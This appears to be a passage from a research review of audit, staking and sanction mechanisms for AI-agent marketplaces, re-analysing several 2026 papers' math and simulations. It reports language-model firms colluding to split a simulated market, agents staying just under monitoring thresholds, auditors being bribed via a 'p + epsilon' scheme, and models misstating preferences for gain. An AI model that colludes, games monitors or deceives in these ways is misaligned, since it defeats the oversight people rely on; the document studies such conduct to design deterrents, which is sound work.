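*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system for vetting "skills", which are packages of instructions and software tools that agents load as needed. The developer pays a fee, and at least five auditors stake money and examine the skill using any methods they choose. Their votes are weighted by reputation, and the skill is approved if auditors with at least 60 percent of the weight vote that it is safe. Auditors on the winning side receive a reward, while those on the losing side forfeit twice the base reward.

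The researchers prove that honest voting is the only equilibrium of a game between one developer and one auditor. The proof assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully and that the bribe is smaller than the amount the auditor would forfeit. But if the other 19 are honest, the twentieth vote can't change the result, so a developer has no reason to pay for it. A developer who wanted a malicious skill approved would try to bribe enough auditors to change the result.

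Shen and colleagues also simulated 600 rounds with 15 honest and five malicious auditors, drawing five at a time. Each auditor started with 100 credits, earned 0.56 for a correct vote and lost 1.12 for a wrong one.

| Type of auditor | Credits at the end | Reputation at the end (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 189 | 745 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 148 | 327 |
| Malicious in half of its rounds | 35 | 12 |
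| Correct 30% of the time | 0 | 6 |

These balances make the design look better than it is, because the simulation paid every auditor as if its reputation were at the maximum. Under SIGIL's actual rule, the reward grows with reputation while the forfeit doesn't. An auditor that is correct 80 percent of the time would lose about 0.08 credits per vote at its final reputation, and more at the lower reputations it had earlier. A newcomer, who starts with 10 percent of the maximum reputation, must vote with the winning side 95 percent of the time to break even.

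The low starting reputation is meant to stop someone from taking over the committee with newly created accounts. In a separate test with 40 percent malicious auditors, committees approved 0.84 percent of malicious skills when newcomers started with a tenth of the maximum reputation, and 7.89 percent when they started with four-tenths. SIGIL therefore keeps out fake auditors partly through a rule that also disadvantages genuine newcomers.

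The researchers then varied the forfeit from 0.25 to 4 times the base reward. At 1.5 times, auditors who were right 65 percent of the time made a profit. At four times, those who were right 80 percent of the time lost about 65 credits over 600 rounds. Shen and colleagues recommend a forfeit of two to three times the base reward. A simple formula explains most of these results. If the forfeit is γ times the reward, an auditor with full reputation breaks even when it is right in γ/(1 + γ) of cases, which is 60 percent at 1.5, 67 percent at 2 and 80 percent at 4. As with operators, the penalty has to be large enough to deter bad work without driving out useful participants.

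### When the majority is wrong

TRUST and SIGIL both treat agreement with the other auditors as a sign of honesty, because neither contract can verify the truth directly. An auditor who wants the reward should therefore vote the way it expects the others to vote. If most auditors are careful and independent, that vote is usually correct. But an auditor who notices a well-hidden problem that most of the others will miss loses money by reporting it.

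The majority of auditors may be wrong more often than the designs assume. TRUST passes a sound segment if at least four of five human auditors approve it. Huang and colleagues put the chance of this at 84.7 percent, with one auditor in ten malicious and the rest wrong 30 percent of the time. Their own formula gives 39 percent, because each auditor has only a 63 percent chance of voting correctly. If a simple majority decided instead, an auditor that always voted wrongly would still be on the winning side 47 percent of the time, and would earn at least 0.7 units per segment instead of losing 4. An honest auditor would earn about 3.4 units, so a bribe of 2.7 would be enough to buy a vote, compared with 7 on the paper's figures.

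Adding auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If five inspectors each misjudge 10 percent of lists independently, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1 percent. If all five run the same language model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10 percent, and a sixth inspector who used another method and got the right answer would lose money for disagreeing.

The 2025 paper contains some evidence that language models share mistakes. Huang and colleagues had six models audit 200 annotated chains of reasoning. The best model was right 67.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote was right 68.7 percent of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote should have reached about 75 percent. In another test, one model approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than a rival's, while a second judged its own more harshly. Several auditors running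 the first model would all favour that model's reasoning.

The researchers also reversed up to 20 percent of the votes to imitate corrupt auditors. TRUST's accuracy fell 9 points, from 72.4 to 63.4 percent, while simple majority voting's fell 7.3 points, from 68.7 to 61.4 percent. TRUST remained more accurate despite the larger drop. Real colluders would be more dangerous than reversed votes scattered over many segments, because they could concentrate on the few jobs that mattered to them.

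A developer who bribes auditors may not have to pay them. Suppose the developer of a malicious skill promises each SIGIL auditor slightly more than three times the base reward for a "safe" vote that ends up on the losing side, and nothing if "safe" wins. An auditor with full reputation then does better by voting "safe" whatever the others do, because the bribe more than covers the forfeit and the missed reward if "safe" loses, and the auditor collects the ordinary reward if it wins. If all the auditors reason this way, the skill passes and the developer owes nothing. Blockchain designers call this the "p + epsilon" attack.

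SIGIL reopens a case if someone later proves that an approved skill was malicious. Each auditor who approved it then forfeits twice the base reward. The person who supplied the evidence gets 30 percent of the forfeited money, the auditors who objected share 40 percent, and the treasury keeps the rest. The objectors' share may be too small to encourage dissent. If three auditors approved a skill and two objected, each objector first loses two base rewards and later gets back 1.2. At full reputation, each objector ends up with a net loss of 0.8 base rewards and each approver with a net loss of 1.0, although the objectors also gain reputation. For a lone objector on a committee of five, dissent is more profitable than approval only if the chance of a reversal is above 58 percent.

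### Coalitions in AgentCity

*AgentCity* tries to work out how large a stake must be when agents may collude. Its basic condition, which resembles the deterrence condition, is that the chance of detection times the stake times the share slashed must exceed the profit from cheating. For valuable tasks, three agents do the same work, and the system accepts a result if two of them agree. Errors are hard to detect when a result has the right format but the wrong meaning, such as a plausible but incorrect customs code. The default assumption is that each honest agent notices such an error half the time.

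Let k be the number of agents, c the number colluding and t the number whose agreement is enough. As long as the honest agents number at least t, the formula puts the chance of detection at

1 − (1 − 0.5)^(k − c).

If fewer than t agents are honest, the chance of catching cheating is zero. With one colluder among three agents, the chance is 75 percent, so if cheating brings in $50 and the system slashes the whole stake, the stake must exceed about $67 to deter it. With two colluders, no stake is large enough because the chance of catching them is zero.

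The formula counts a manipulation as caught when a single honest agent notices it, which doesn't fit the voting rule. If one of three agents colludes and only one of the two honest agents notices, the other honest agent votes with the colluder and the false result wins two to one. The last two columns show what happens if the vote decides the outcome.

| Agents on the task | Colluders | Detection by the formula | Stake needed | Detection if the vote decides | Stake needed |
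|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | $67 | 25% | $200 |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | no stake works | 0% | no stake works |
| 5 | 1 | 94% | $53 | 31% | $160 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | $57 | 13% | $400 |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | no stake works | 0% | no stake works |

*AgentCity* puts the chance that an honest agent notices at between 33 and 67 percent. At 33 percent, with one colluder among three, the required stake is $91 under the formula and about $460 under the vote.

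The paper's formula also includes the probability that a coalition forms. If colluders held two of the three seats on one task in ten and one seat on the rest, the formula would give an average detection chance of 67.5 percent and a stake of about $74. But colluders who know they hold two seats can cheat on that task without risk and behave on the others, so averaging is safe only if agents cannot tell who else is working on the task.

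*AgentCity* tries to limit coalitions of fake agents by requiring a registration stake of 1,000 units for each agent. Fifty fakes would have to lock up 50,000 units, but they would get the stake back on leaving. If capital costs 1 percent a month, the real cost is therefore 500 units a month. If those 50 fakes joined 100 honest agents, they would hold at least two seats on about a quarter of randomly drawn panels of three. *AgentCity* also flags agents whose votes on proposals look too similar. This may catch careless colluders, but it could equally flag honest agents that run on the same model.

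### Harm without a culprit

Sometimes several agents cause harm together even though each did its own job correctly. For example, one agent might return eight-digit customs codes and a second might add two zeros to make them ten digits, both as their contracts require, and the importer then pays the wrong duty. An auditor who compares each agent's work with its instructions finds no violation, so nobody's bond is forfeited.

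SIGIL is meant to prevent some harm of this kind when an agent loads several skills. By default, the agent may take an action only if every loaded skill is allowed to take it. If one skill may only read customer files and another may only send email, the agent has to ask the user before doing either. Shen and colleagues note that this rule does not stop skills from causing harm through the text they pass to one another.

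When one agent made the first mistake, an auditor can try to trace it. The 2026 version of TRUST maps which agent sent what to whom and checks the agents in that order. It classes an agent that received good input and produced bad output as the source of the failure. Agents that only passed the error on are not at fault, but a reviewer that approved it is negligent. Huang and colleagues report that this method finds the source in 70 percent of cases, against 54 to 63 percent for standard methods. Slashing bonds on this basis would punish the wrong agent, or nobody, in three cases out of ten. To deter a $50 gain with one job in ten audited, the bond would have to rise from $500 to about $714. If a message arrives garbled or in the wrong format, the algorithm also identifies the agent that received it as the source, so that agent could lose its bond for an error it didn't make.

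A marketplace could avoid having to find out who was at fault by taking every member's bond when a group's work fails. Each member would lose the full amount, unlike in a pool that divides one loss among its members. Suppose each of the other members makes an honest mistake on 5 percent of jobs, any single mistake spoils the result, and the marketplace audits one job in ten. When someone else has already spoiled the job, a member's guessing doesn't change whether it loses its bond, so the bond has to be larger than $500. The table shows what this costs a member that makes no mistakes.

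| Members | Bond each | Average loss from others' mistakes | Cost of the bond | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $526 | $2.63 | $5.26 | $7.89 |
| 3 | $554 | $5.40 | $5.54 | $10.94 |
| 5 | $614 | $11.39 | $6.14 | $17.53 |

With a surplus of $10 per job, a careful operator would join a pair but not a group of three. The arrangement is unfair to innocent operators and drives them away.

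Shared bonds give members a reason to choose their partners carefully and check each other's work beforehand. But once a member has guessed, a partner that reports it forfeits its own bond too, so the partner does better to keep quiet and hope that no auditor comes. Returning the bond of the first member to report would fix this, as long as the guilty member can't claim the refund by reporting itself.

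### Public sanctions in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether public penalties can stop language models from colluding. The experiment simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make two products. They could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits. In this setting, models tend to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

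The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a fixed text forbidding collusion. In the third, a program watched the public market data for signs of market division and applied a published scale of sanctions. The scale started with a warning, moved to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and ended with a temporary suspension from the market. Firms could earn relief by competing again. Both firms received notice of their status every round.

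Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much further the market was divided than competing firms would divide it on their own.

| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | $79,829 |
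| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Public sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% | $66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the average score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the score was higher with the ban than without it.

The threat of penalties alone did not keep the firms honest. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The firms seem to have learned from being punished, whereas the deterrence condition describes an operator that calculates the penalty beforehand and complies from the start. The notices may also have affected behavior by reminding the firms every round what the program checked for. The comparison cannot separate the effect of these reminders from that of the financial penalties.

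The program follows fixed thresholds and uses only public data, so there is no auditor to bribe. The researchers acknowledge that firms could still learn to stay just below the thresholds. The signals also don't always identify a culprit, since one firm's share of a product rises when its rival stops making it.

The experiment did not use bonds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the same deterrence condition, pS ≥ g, with fines and losses from suspension in place of S. The fines came out of each round's profit, and the firms could not leave the market. In an open marketplace, an operator could take its profits and disappear before the first fine, but a deposit would still be there to cover the fine.

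## What simulations show about using audits and bonds together

The inequality pS ≥ g assumes that operators respond to expected losses. In a simulation, researchers can drop this assumption, let agents react in their own way, and count the violations. Several research groups have built markets with audits, stakes or similar penalties, but none of the studies below measures how much the effect of audits depends on the size of the bond.

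### What a test of the interaction needs

The simplest test runs the same market with neither mechanism, with audits only, with bonds only, and with both. Calculating the interaction requires results from all four versions.

Simulating each mechanism only as on or off is a crude test of how they interact. It will nearly always show that audits and bonds are complements, because a bond deters nobody without audits, and audits without bonds achieve little unless an adverse finding costs the operator something else, such as its fee. Testing several levels of each is better, because whether they are complements or substitutes can depend on their starting levels.

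The deterrence condition also applies only to agents that can change their conduct. Penalties can reduce violations by deterring agents, which behave better because they expect to lose money, or by removing the worst agents from the market. Removal works even on agents that cannot react to anything.

Finally, the researchers should count actual violations instead of adverse findings, because more audits produce more findings even if conduct stays the same. The earlier experiments don't meet these standards. SIGIL's simulated auditors had fixed error rates, and the solver and auditor that Agarwal and colleagues trained could adapt but had no bonds to lose.

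### How far a stake can replace audits

*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to mapping audits and bonds together. AME is a system for dividing the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who supplied the data, models and prompts. The firms that provide the computing power post stakes, because they could skip some of the work and still collect the fee.

In the model, honest work costs a provider about 60 percent of its fee, and cheating saves about 80 percent of that cost. On a $100 job, g is therefore about $48. A random check always exposes cheating, and the provider then loses the fee, the stake and, because its reputation suffers, some future business. If L is the present value of that business, honesty pays when

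p(S + fee + L) > g.

This is the deterrence condition with two more potential losses added. If one in ten jobs is audited and there is no reputation system, the stake on a typical $100 job has to exceed $380.

Shi and colleagues suggest that even a provider with a low stake has no reason to cheat once the future business it would lose is worth at least as much as cheating saves. Their inequality doesn't support this, because the provider loses that business only if an audit catches it. At an audit rate of one in ten, the business would have to be worth about $380, not $48, to replace the stake.

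Costs and savings differ between jobs, so the researchers drew them at random and calculated the share of draws in which a given stake would be large enough, which they call the safety probability. Their map covers audit rates from 3 to 30 percent and stakes from zero to 15 times the fee, with 1,000 random draws at each of 2,400 points. For a given safety probability, a higher audit rate goes with a smaller stake, so audits and stakes are substitutes. The inequality guarantees this pattern, since the map calculates incentives and does not simulate behaviour.

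The paper gives two safety figures for an audit rate of 10 percent and a stake of seven times the fee, one over 99.9 percent and the other about 96 percent. The higher figure is correct if the marketplace actually audits one job in ten. In 50,000 draws at that fixed rate, a stake of about 5.5 times the fee was enough for 99 percent of jobs. The lower figure comes from the map, where the formula reduces the audit rate when work is expensive, so a nominal 10 percent becomes about 8.2 percent on a typical job. This probably explains at least part of the gap, although the map's stated formulas give roughly 98 percent at that point. A marketplace would lose some of its safety in the same way if it audited only one job in twelve after promising one in ten.

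The reduced rate also affects the paper's claim that below an audit rate of 5 percent, even a stake of 15 times the fee cannot achieve 99 percent safety. Shi and colleagues call this an "ungovernable threshold", but under the inequality the required stake is finite for any audit rate above zero. The next table scales their fixed-rate result to other audit rates on a $100 job and adds the cost of locking up the stake, at 1 percent per job as in the base case.

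| Actual audit rate | Stake for 99% safety | Cost of the stake per job |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $225 | $2.25 |
| 10% | $549 | $5.49 |
| 5% | $1,199 | $11.99 |
| 3% | $2,065 | $20.65 |
| 1% | $6,394 | $63.94 |

At an actual audit rate of 5 percent, a stake of 12 times the fee is enough. The threshold on the map comes from capping stakes at 15 times the fee and using a reduced audit rate. There is a real minimum audit rate, but it depends on the cost of capital, which the model leaves out. An honest provider earns about $40 on a $100 job, so if capital costs 1 percent of the stake per job, the provider cannot afford a stake above $4,000. With that stake, 99 percent safety requires an audit rate of about 1.6 percent. A higher cost of capital would raise this minimum, as would false positives, which the model also omits.

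### When agents learn from their own results

Shi and colleagues also simulated 100 simple learning programs over 500 rounds. Each program kept running estimates of the payoffs from honesty and from cheating. It usually chose the option with the higher estimate, but occasionally chose at random. Each new result moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards that result.

| Setting | Audit rate | Stake at risk | Reputation counts | Honest choices at the end |
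|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0% | no | no | 1.2% |
| Stakes and some audits | 10% | yes | no | 89.1% |
| Stakes, some audits and reputation | 10% | yes | yes | 95.7% |
| Stakes and full audits | 100% | yes | no | 98.8% |

The highest and lowest figures are probably as extreme as this design allows. By the last round, the programs still chose at random about 2.4 percent of the time. If half of those choices were dishonest, a program that preferred honesty would cheat 1.2 percent of the time. So with full audits every program seems to have learned to prefer honesty, and with no enforcement every program learned to prefer cheating. On the same assumption, with stakes and 10 percent audits, about ten in a hundred programs still preferred cheating, and adding reputation reduced that to about three. Shi and colleagues estimate that adding reputation had as much effect as raising the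 audit rate from 10 to 14 percent.

Some programs may have kept cheating because, by luck, no audit had caught them. A program that cheats ten times has a 35 percent chance of escaping every audit when the audit rate is one in ten, and a 60 percent chance when it is one in twenty. Doubling the stake at the lower rate would keep the expected penalty the same, but more programs would go a long time without a penalty. Frequent audits may therefore deter agents that learn by trial and error more than the product pS implies. An operator that calculates the expected penalty from the marketplace's rules would not be misled by a lucky run.

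The experiment cannot measure the interaction because it has no setting with audits but no stakes. The second setting, misleadingly named "Stake-Only", includes audits of one job in ten. The model makes the missing result fairly easy to predict. With 10 percent audits and no stake, cheating on a $100 job saves $48 and loses the fee one time in ten, or $10 on average. Nearly every program should learn to cheat, as it would with a stake and no audits. The interaction would then be about +88 points, almost the whole effect. With full audits, losing the $100 fee deters cheating without any stake, so the stake adds nothing and the interaction is about zero.

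### Why scripted agents reveal little about deterrence

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) used SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) to simulate markets of five to ten agents in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. SWARM's controls include random audits and staking. Most of the agents followed scripts. Honest agents usually made good progress on their tasks, opportunists made moderate and erratic progress, and deceptive agents produced signals of quality with little real work behind them.

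The seven scenarios were an unregulated market, a strictly regulated market, a more lightly regulated market, a market under attack, a mixed population with several kinds of bad agent, a group of colluders, and a group of "threshold dancers" that stayed just within the limits. The researchers ran each scenario five times. Their main measure, toxicity, is the average estimated probability that an accepted interaction is harmful.

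Starting from the strict scenario, they changed only the audit rate.

| Audit rate | Toxicity | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2985 | 111.89 |
| 5% | 0.2986 | 111.63 |
| 10% | 0.2995 | 109.31 |
| 25% | 0.2996 | 108.50 |
| 50% | 0.2998 | 106.74 |

Toxicity rose slightly, by far less than it varied between runs, and welfare fell by almost 5 percent. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties are too small. The first explanation does not fit the table, because toxicity was no higher without audits. The second might be right for other agents, but most of these agents could not respond to a penalty of any size.

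Another of their tests shows this more clearly. It raised the share of the harm that agents had to pay for from zero to 100 percent. Welfare fell from 262 to −68, while average toxicity stayed at exactly 0.3150. Agents that could respond would surely have changed their behavior as their profits disappeared. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their scripted agents treat audits and taxes as accounting penalties. In a companion simulation where agents could learn and the market adjusted its standards for accepting work, toxicity fell by 34 percent.

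Of the controls varied in the simulations, the circuit breaker had the largest effect on toxicity. It freezes agents whose recent toxicity is too high. With the threshold at 0.35, toxicity was 0.30, compared with about 0.33 at the other thresholds. A freeze can work on a scripted agent because it temporarily removes the agent from the market.

The paper's headline finding, that strict governance cut welfare by 40 percent without reducing toxicity, is also weaker than it looks. Unlike the unregulated market, the strict one had an adversarial agent and an extra opportunist, and its harmful interactions did more damage. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the rules with that of worse agents.

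SWARM defines staking as a minimum deposit that an agent partly loses after a violation. None of the paper's five series of tests varies the deposit, either alone or with audits. SWARM's software page lists staking as an available control but gives no results for it, and the key findings on the project's SWARM summary page do not include staking.

Even a run that varied both audits and bonds might reveal little about how they interact. SWARM adds up the costs of all its controls, so an agent pays its tax plus its audit penalty plus its staking cost. The deterrence condition instead multiplies the audit rate by the stake. If the costs are only added, raising the audit rate does not make the stake a stronger deterrent, unless the software slashes stakes only after an audit finds a violation. Without that rule, a simulation with additive costs and scripted agents would find no interaction because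 its design includes none.

### Stakes that remove bad agents

In *BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the stake works mainly by removing deviating agents' influence over training. The agents are simulated robots that learn to cross a grid without colliding. Each robot deposits tokens, and a detector compares its moves with those the shared control program recommended. A robot that deviates unusually far loses its deposit. The others get theirs back with a 10 percent reward and, in some versions, a share of the forfeited deposits. A robot's token balance determines how much it influences further training, and a robot whose balance falls too low loses its influence.

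A bad robot is sure to be excluded eventually if its balance falls on average. Let b be the most it can gain when the detector does not flag it. The balance falls on average if the chance of a flag stays above

b/(S + b).

When the system destroys forfeited deposits, b is 0.1S and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The threshold rises to 3/13, or about 23 percent, if the system redistributes half of the deposits, and to one-third if it redistributes all of them, because a bad robot that escapes detection also collects compensation. In all three cases, the detector can miss most deviations and still drive the robot out.

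The size of the deposit does not affect this threshold, because gains and losses are both proportional to it. If the detector flags a bad robot only 5 percent of the time and the system destroys forfeited funds, the robot's balance grows on average, however large the deposit. A larger deposit helps only above the threshold, where it empties the account faster. In this design, then, stakes can replace detection for deterring bad agents but not for removing them. That would change if the reward for a clean record were a fixed sum.

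The detector flags robots that deviate much more than average, but bad robots raise that average. With eight robots, it can flag at most two at a time, even if five are bad.

The experiments trained eight robots, three or five of them adversaries, then tested the resulting control program with up to 128 robots. The most useful comparison is between the full system and a version that recorded flags but attached no consequences to them. With adversaries present in both training and testing, the full system had fewer collisions and a higher success rate in all 24 settings. In the best case, with 64 robots and obstacles on 15 percent of the grid, the collision rate fell from 37.1 to 24.0 percent, and the share of tests in which every honest robot reached its goal rose from 89 to 95 percent.

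Redistributing forfeits also worked better than destroying them in all 24 settings of a separate test in which the adversaries took part only in training. It reduced the collision rate by an average of 5.4 points when three of the eight training robots were adversaries, and by 3.8 points when five were. The smaller benefit with five adversaries is consistent with more undetected adversaries collecting compensation.

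These results show that detection is more useful when it has consequences, which is evidence of a kind of complementarity. They do not show that stakes deter anyone, because the adversaries followed fixed rules for blocking paths or occupying goals. Huang, Lee and colleagues derive a condition for deterrence but say that their experiments do not test it. They also did not vary the deposit or how often the system sampled the robots' moves. The 24 settings share the same trained programs, so their results are not independent confirmations.

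### Language models in a marketplace

Language models can at least change their plans after a penalty. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market for three goods with 18 agents, each running on DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to maximise its own total utility. Each agent could produce only one of the goods and gained by consuming the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing.

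Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. After round 50, they gradually added 16 agents scripted to cheat. The last column gives the average utility of the honest agents, summed over all rounds.

| Rules | How they work | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral party can carry out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents choose whom to trade with | 1,352 |
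| Governance | A monitor warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Victims can pay to file a complaint | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

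The list includes neither posted bonds nor random audits. Contracting is closest to a bond because a breach carries a penalty of 6 units of utility, but nobody deposits anything in advance. Governance is closest to an audit, but the monitor sees every trade, so there is no audit rate to vary.

Contracting did worse than communication alone, mainly because it reduced trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracting and 12,563 without it. They rejected many contracts or let them expire, and they breached 21 percent of those that came due. Some of these breaches may have come from the scripted cheats, which no penalty could deter. Ng and Shen think the risk of a penalty discouraged self-interested agents from signing. A bond could similarly discourage honest operators who fear mistaken findings.

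Mediation did best because it prevents cheating instead of punishing it. When both sides use the mediator, neither can withhold its goods. Like escrow, however, a mediator can guarantee only that an agent delivers the customs codes, not that it looked them up.

Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Governance and contracting each differed from communication alone by about 7 percent. In a later test of mediation, replacing the scripted cheats with badly instructed saboteurs raised the honest agents' utility by 14 percent. They tested no combinations and left that to future work.

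### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment could test all 16 combinations of four audit rates and four bond sizes in the customs marketplace. Suppose operators' gains from guessing are spread evenly between $0 and $100, audits are accurate, and a caught operator loses the bond and nothing else. The deterrence condition then predicts the following compliance rates.

| Audit rate | No bond | $200 bond | $400 bond | $800 bond |
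|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The grid includes both positive and negative predicted interactions. Doubling both the audit rate and the bond should produce an interaction of +10 points when starting from 5 percent audits and a $200 bond, and −20 points when starting from 10 percent and $400. If the results differed from these predictions, the pattern could help explain why. For example, if compliance rose with the audit rate but hardly at all with the bond, that would suggest that the agents learn from experience and seldom see a penalty.

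Language models are reasonable subjects for such a test. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of systems that assign people to places according to their stated preferences, reports that models misstated their preferences when doing so benefited them. The models also mentioned specific mechanisms and their best strategies without prompting. An agent in the customs market might likewise recognise a textbook inspection game and play the known best strategy. To reduce this risk, the researchers should present the task as ordinary work, use several models, and vary the wording of the instructions, since wording strongly affected compliance in the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues.

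Each agent would act as an operator and choose whether to look up the codes, guess them, decline the job or leave the market. Its score would include the cost of locking up the bond. The marketplace would announce the audit rate in half the runs, and agents would infer it in the other half. How agents behave in the first few jobs, before anyone has lost a bond, would show whether the announcement alone deters guessing. Running the same grid with scripted agents would serve as a control, because any improvement in those runs must come from removing bad agents.

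A second stage could add the complications that matter most in theory. Letting the auditor choose its own audit rate would test whether larger bonds reduce auditing. Adding a false-positive rate of 5 percent would test whether larger bonds drive out honest operators. Letting agents hide evidence or return under new names would show whether larger bonds lead to more evasion.

The main outcome should be the share of all delivered lists that agents guessed, which the researchers can read directly from the simulation. They should also record:

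- how many honest operators leave, and how much the rest lose to wrongful forfeits;
- how many audits actually take place;
- the total cost of audits and locked-up capital per job.

They should report the interaction in percentage points, with its margin of error, for each part of the grid.

Measuring how audits and bonds interact takes more runs than most of these studies have used. *AgentCity* warns that with five runs per setting, a measured effect of 0.8 standard deviations could reflect a true effect anywhere from about zero to 2.1, and it plans at least 20. Estimating an interaction takes twice as many runs per setting as a simple comparison with the same precision, because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two. If compliance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interaction estimate has a margin of error of about 18 points with five runs per setting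 and about 9 with 20. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 62 runs per setting, or nearly 1,000 for the whole grid. Each run should count as one observation, however many agents it contains, because agents in the same market influence one another.

No simulation can show how a firm would respond to losing $500 of its own money. A marketplace could find out by randomly assigning audit rates and bond sizes to real operators. It would need to check some jobs secretly, without penalties, to learn how many lists were guesses. It would also owe compensation to importers who received bad lists because their operators were assigned a low audit rate and a small bond.
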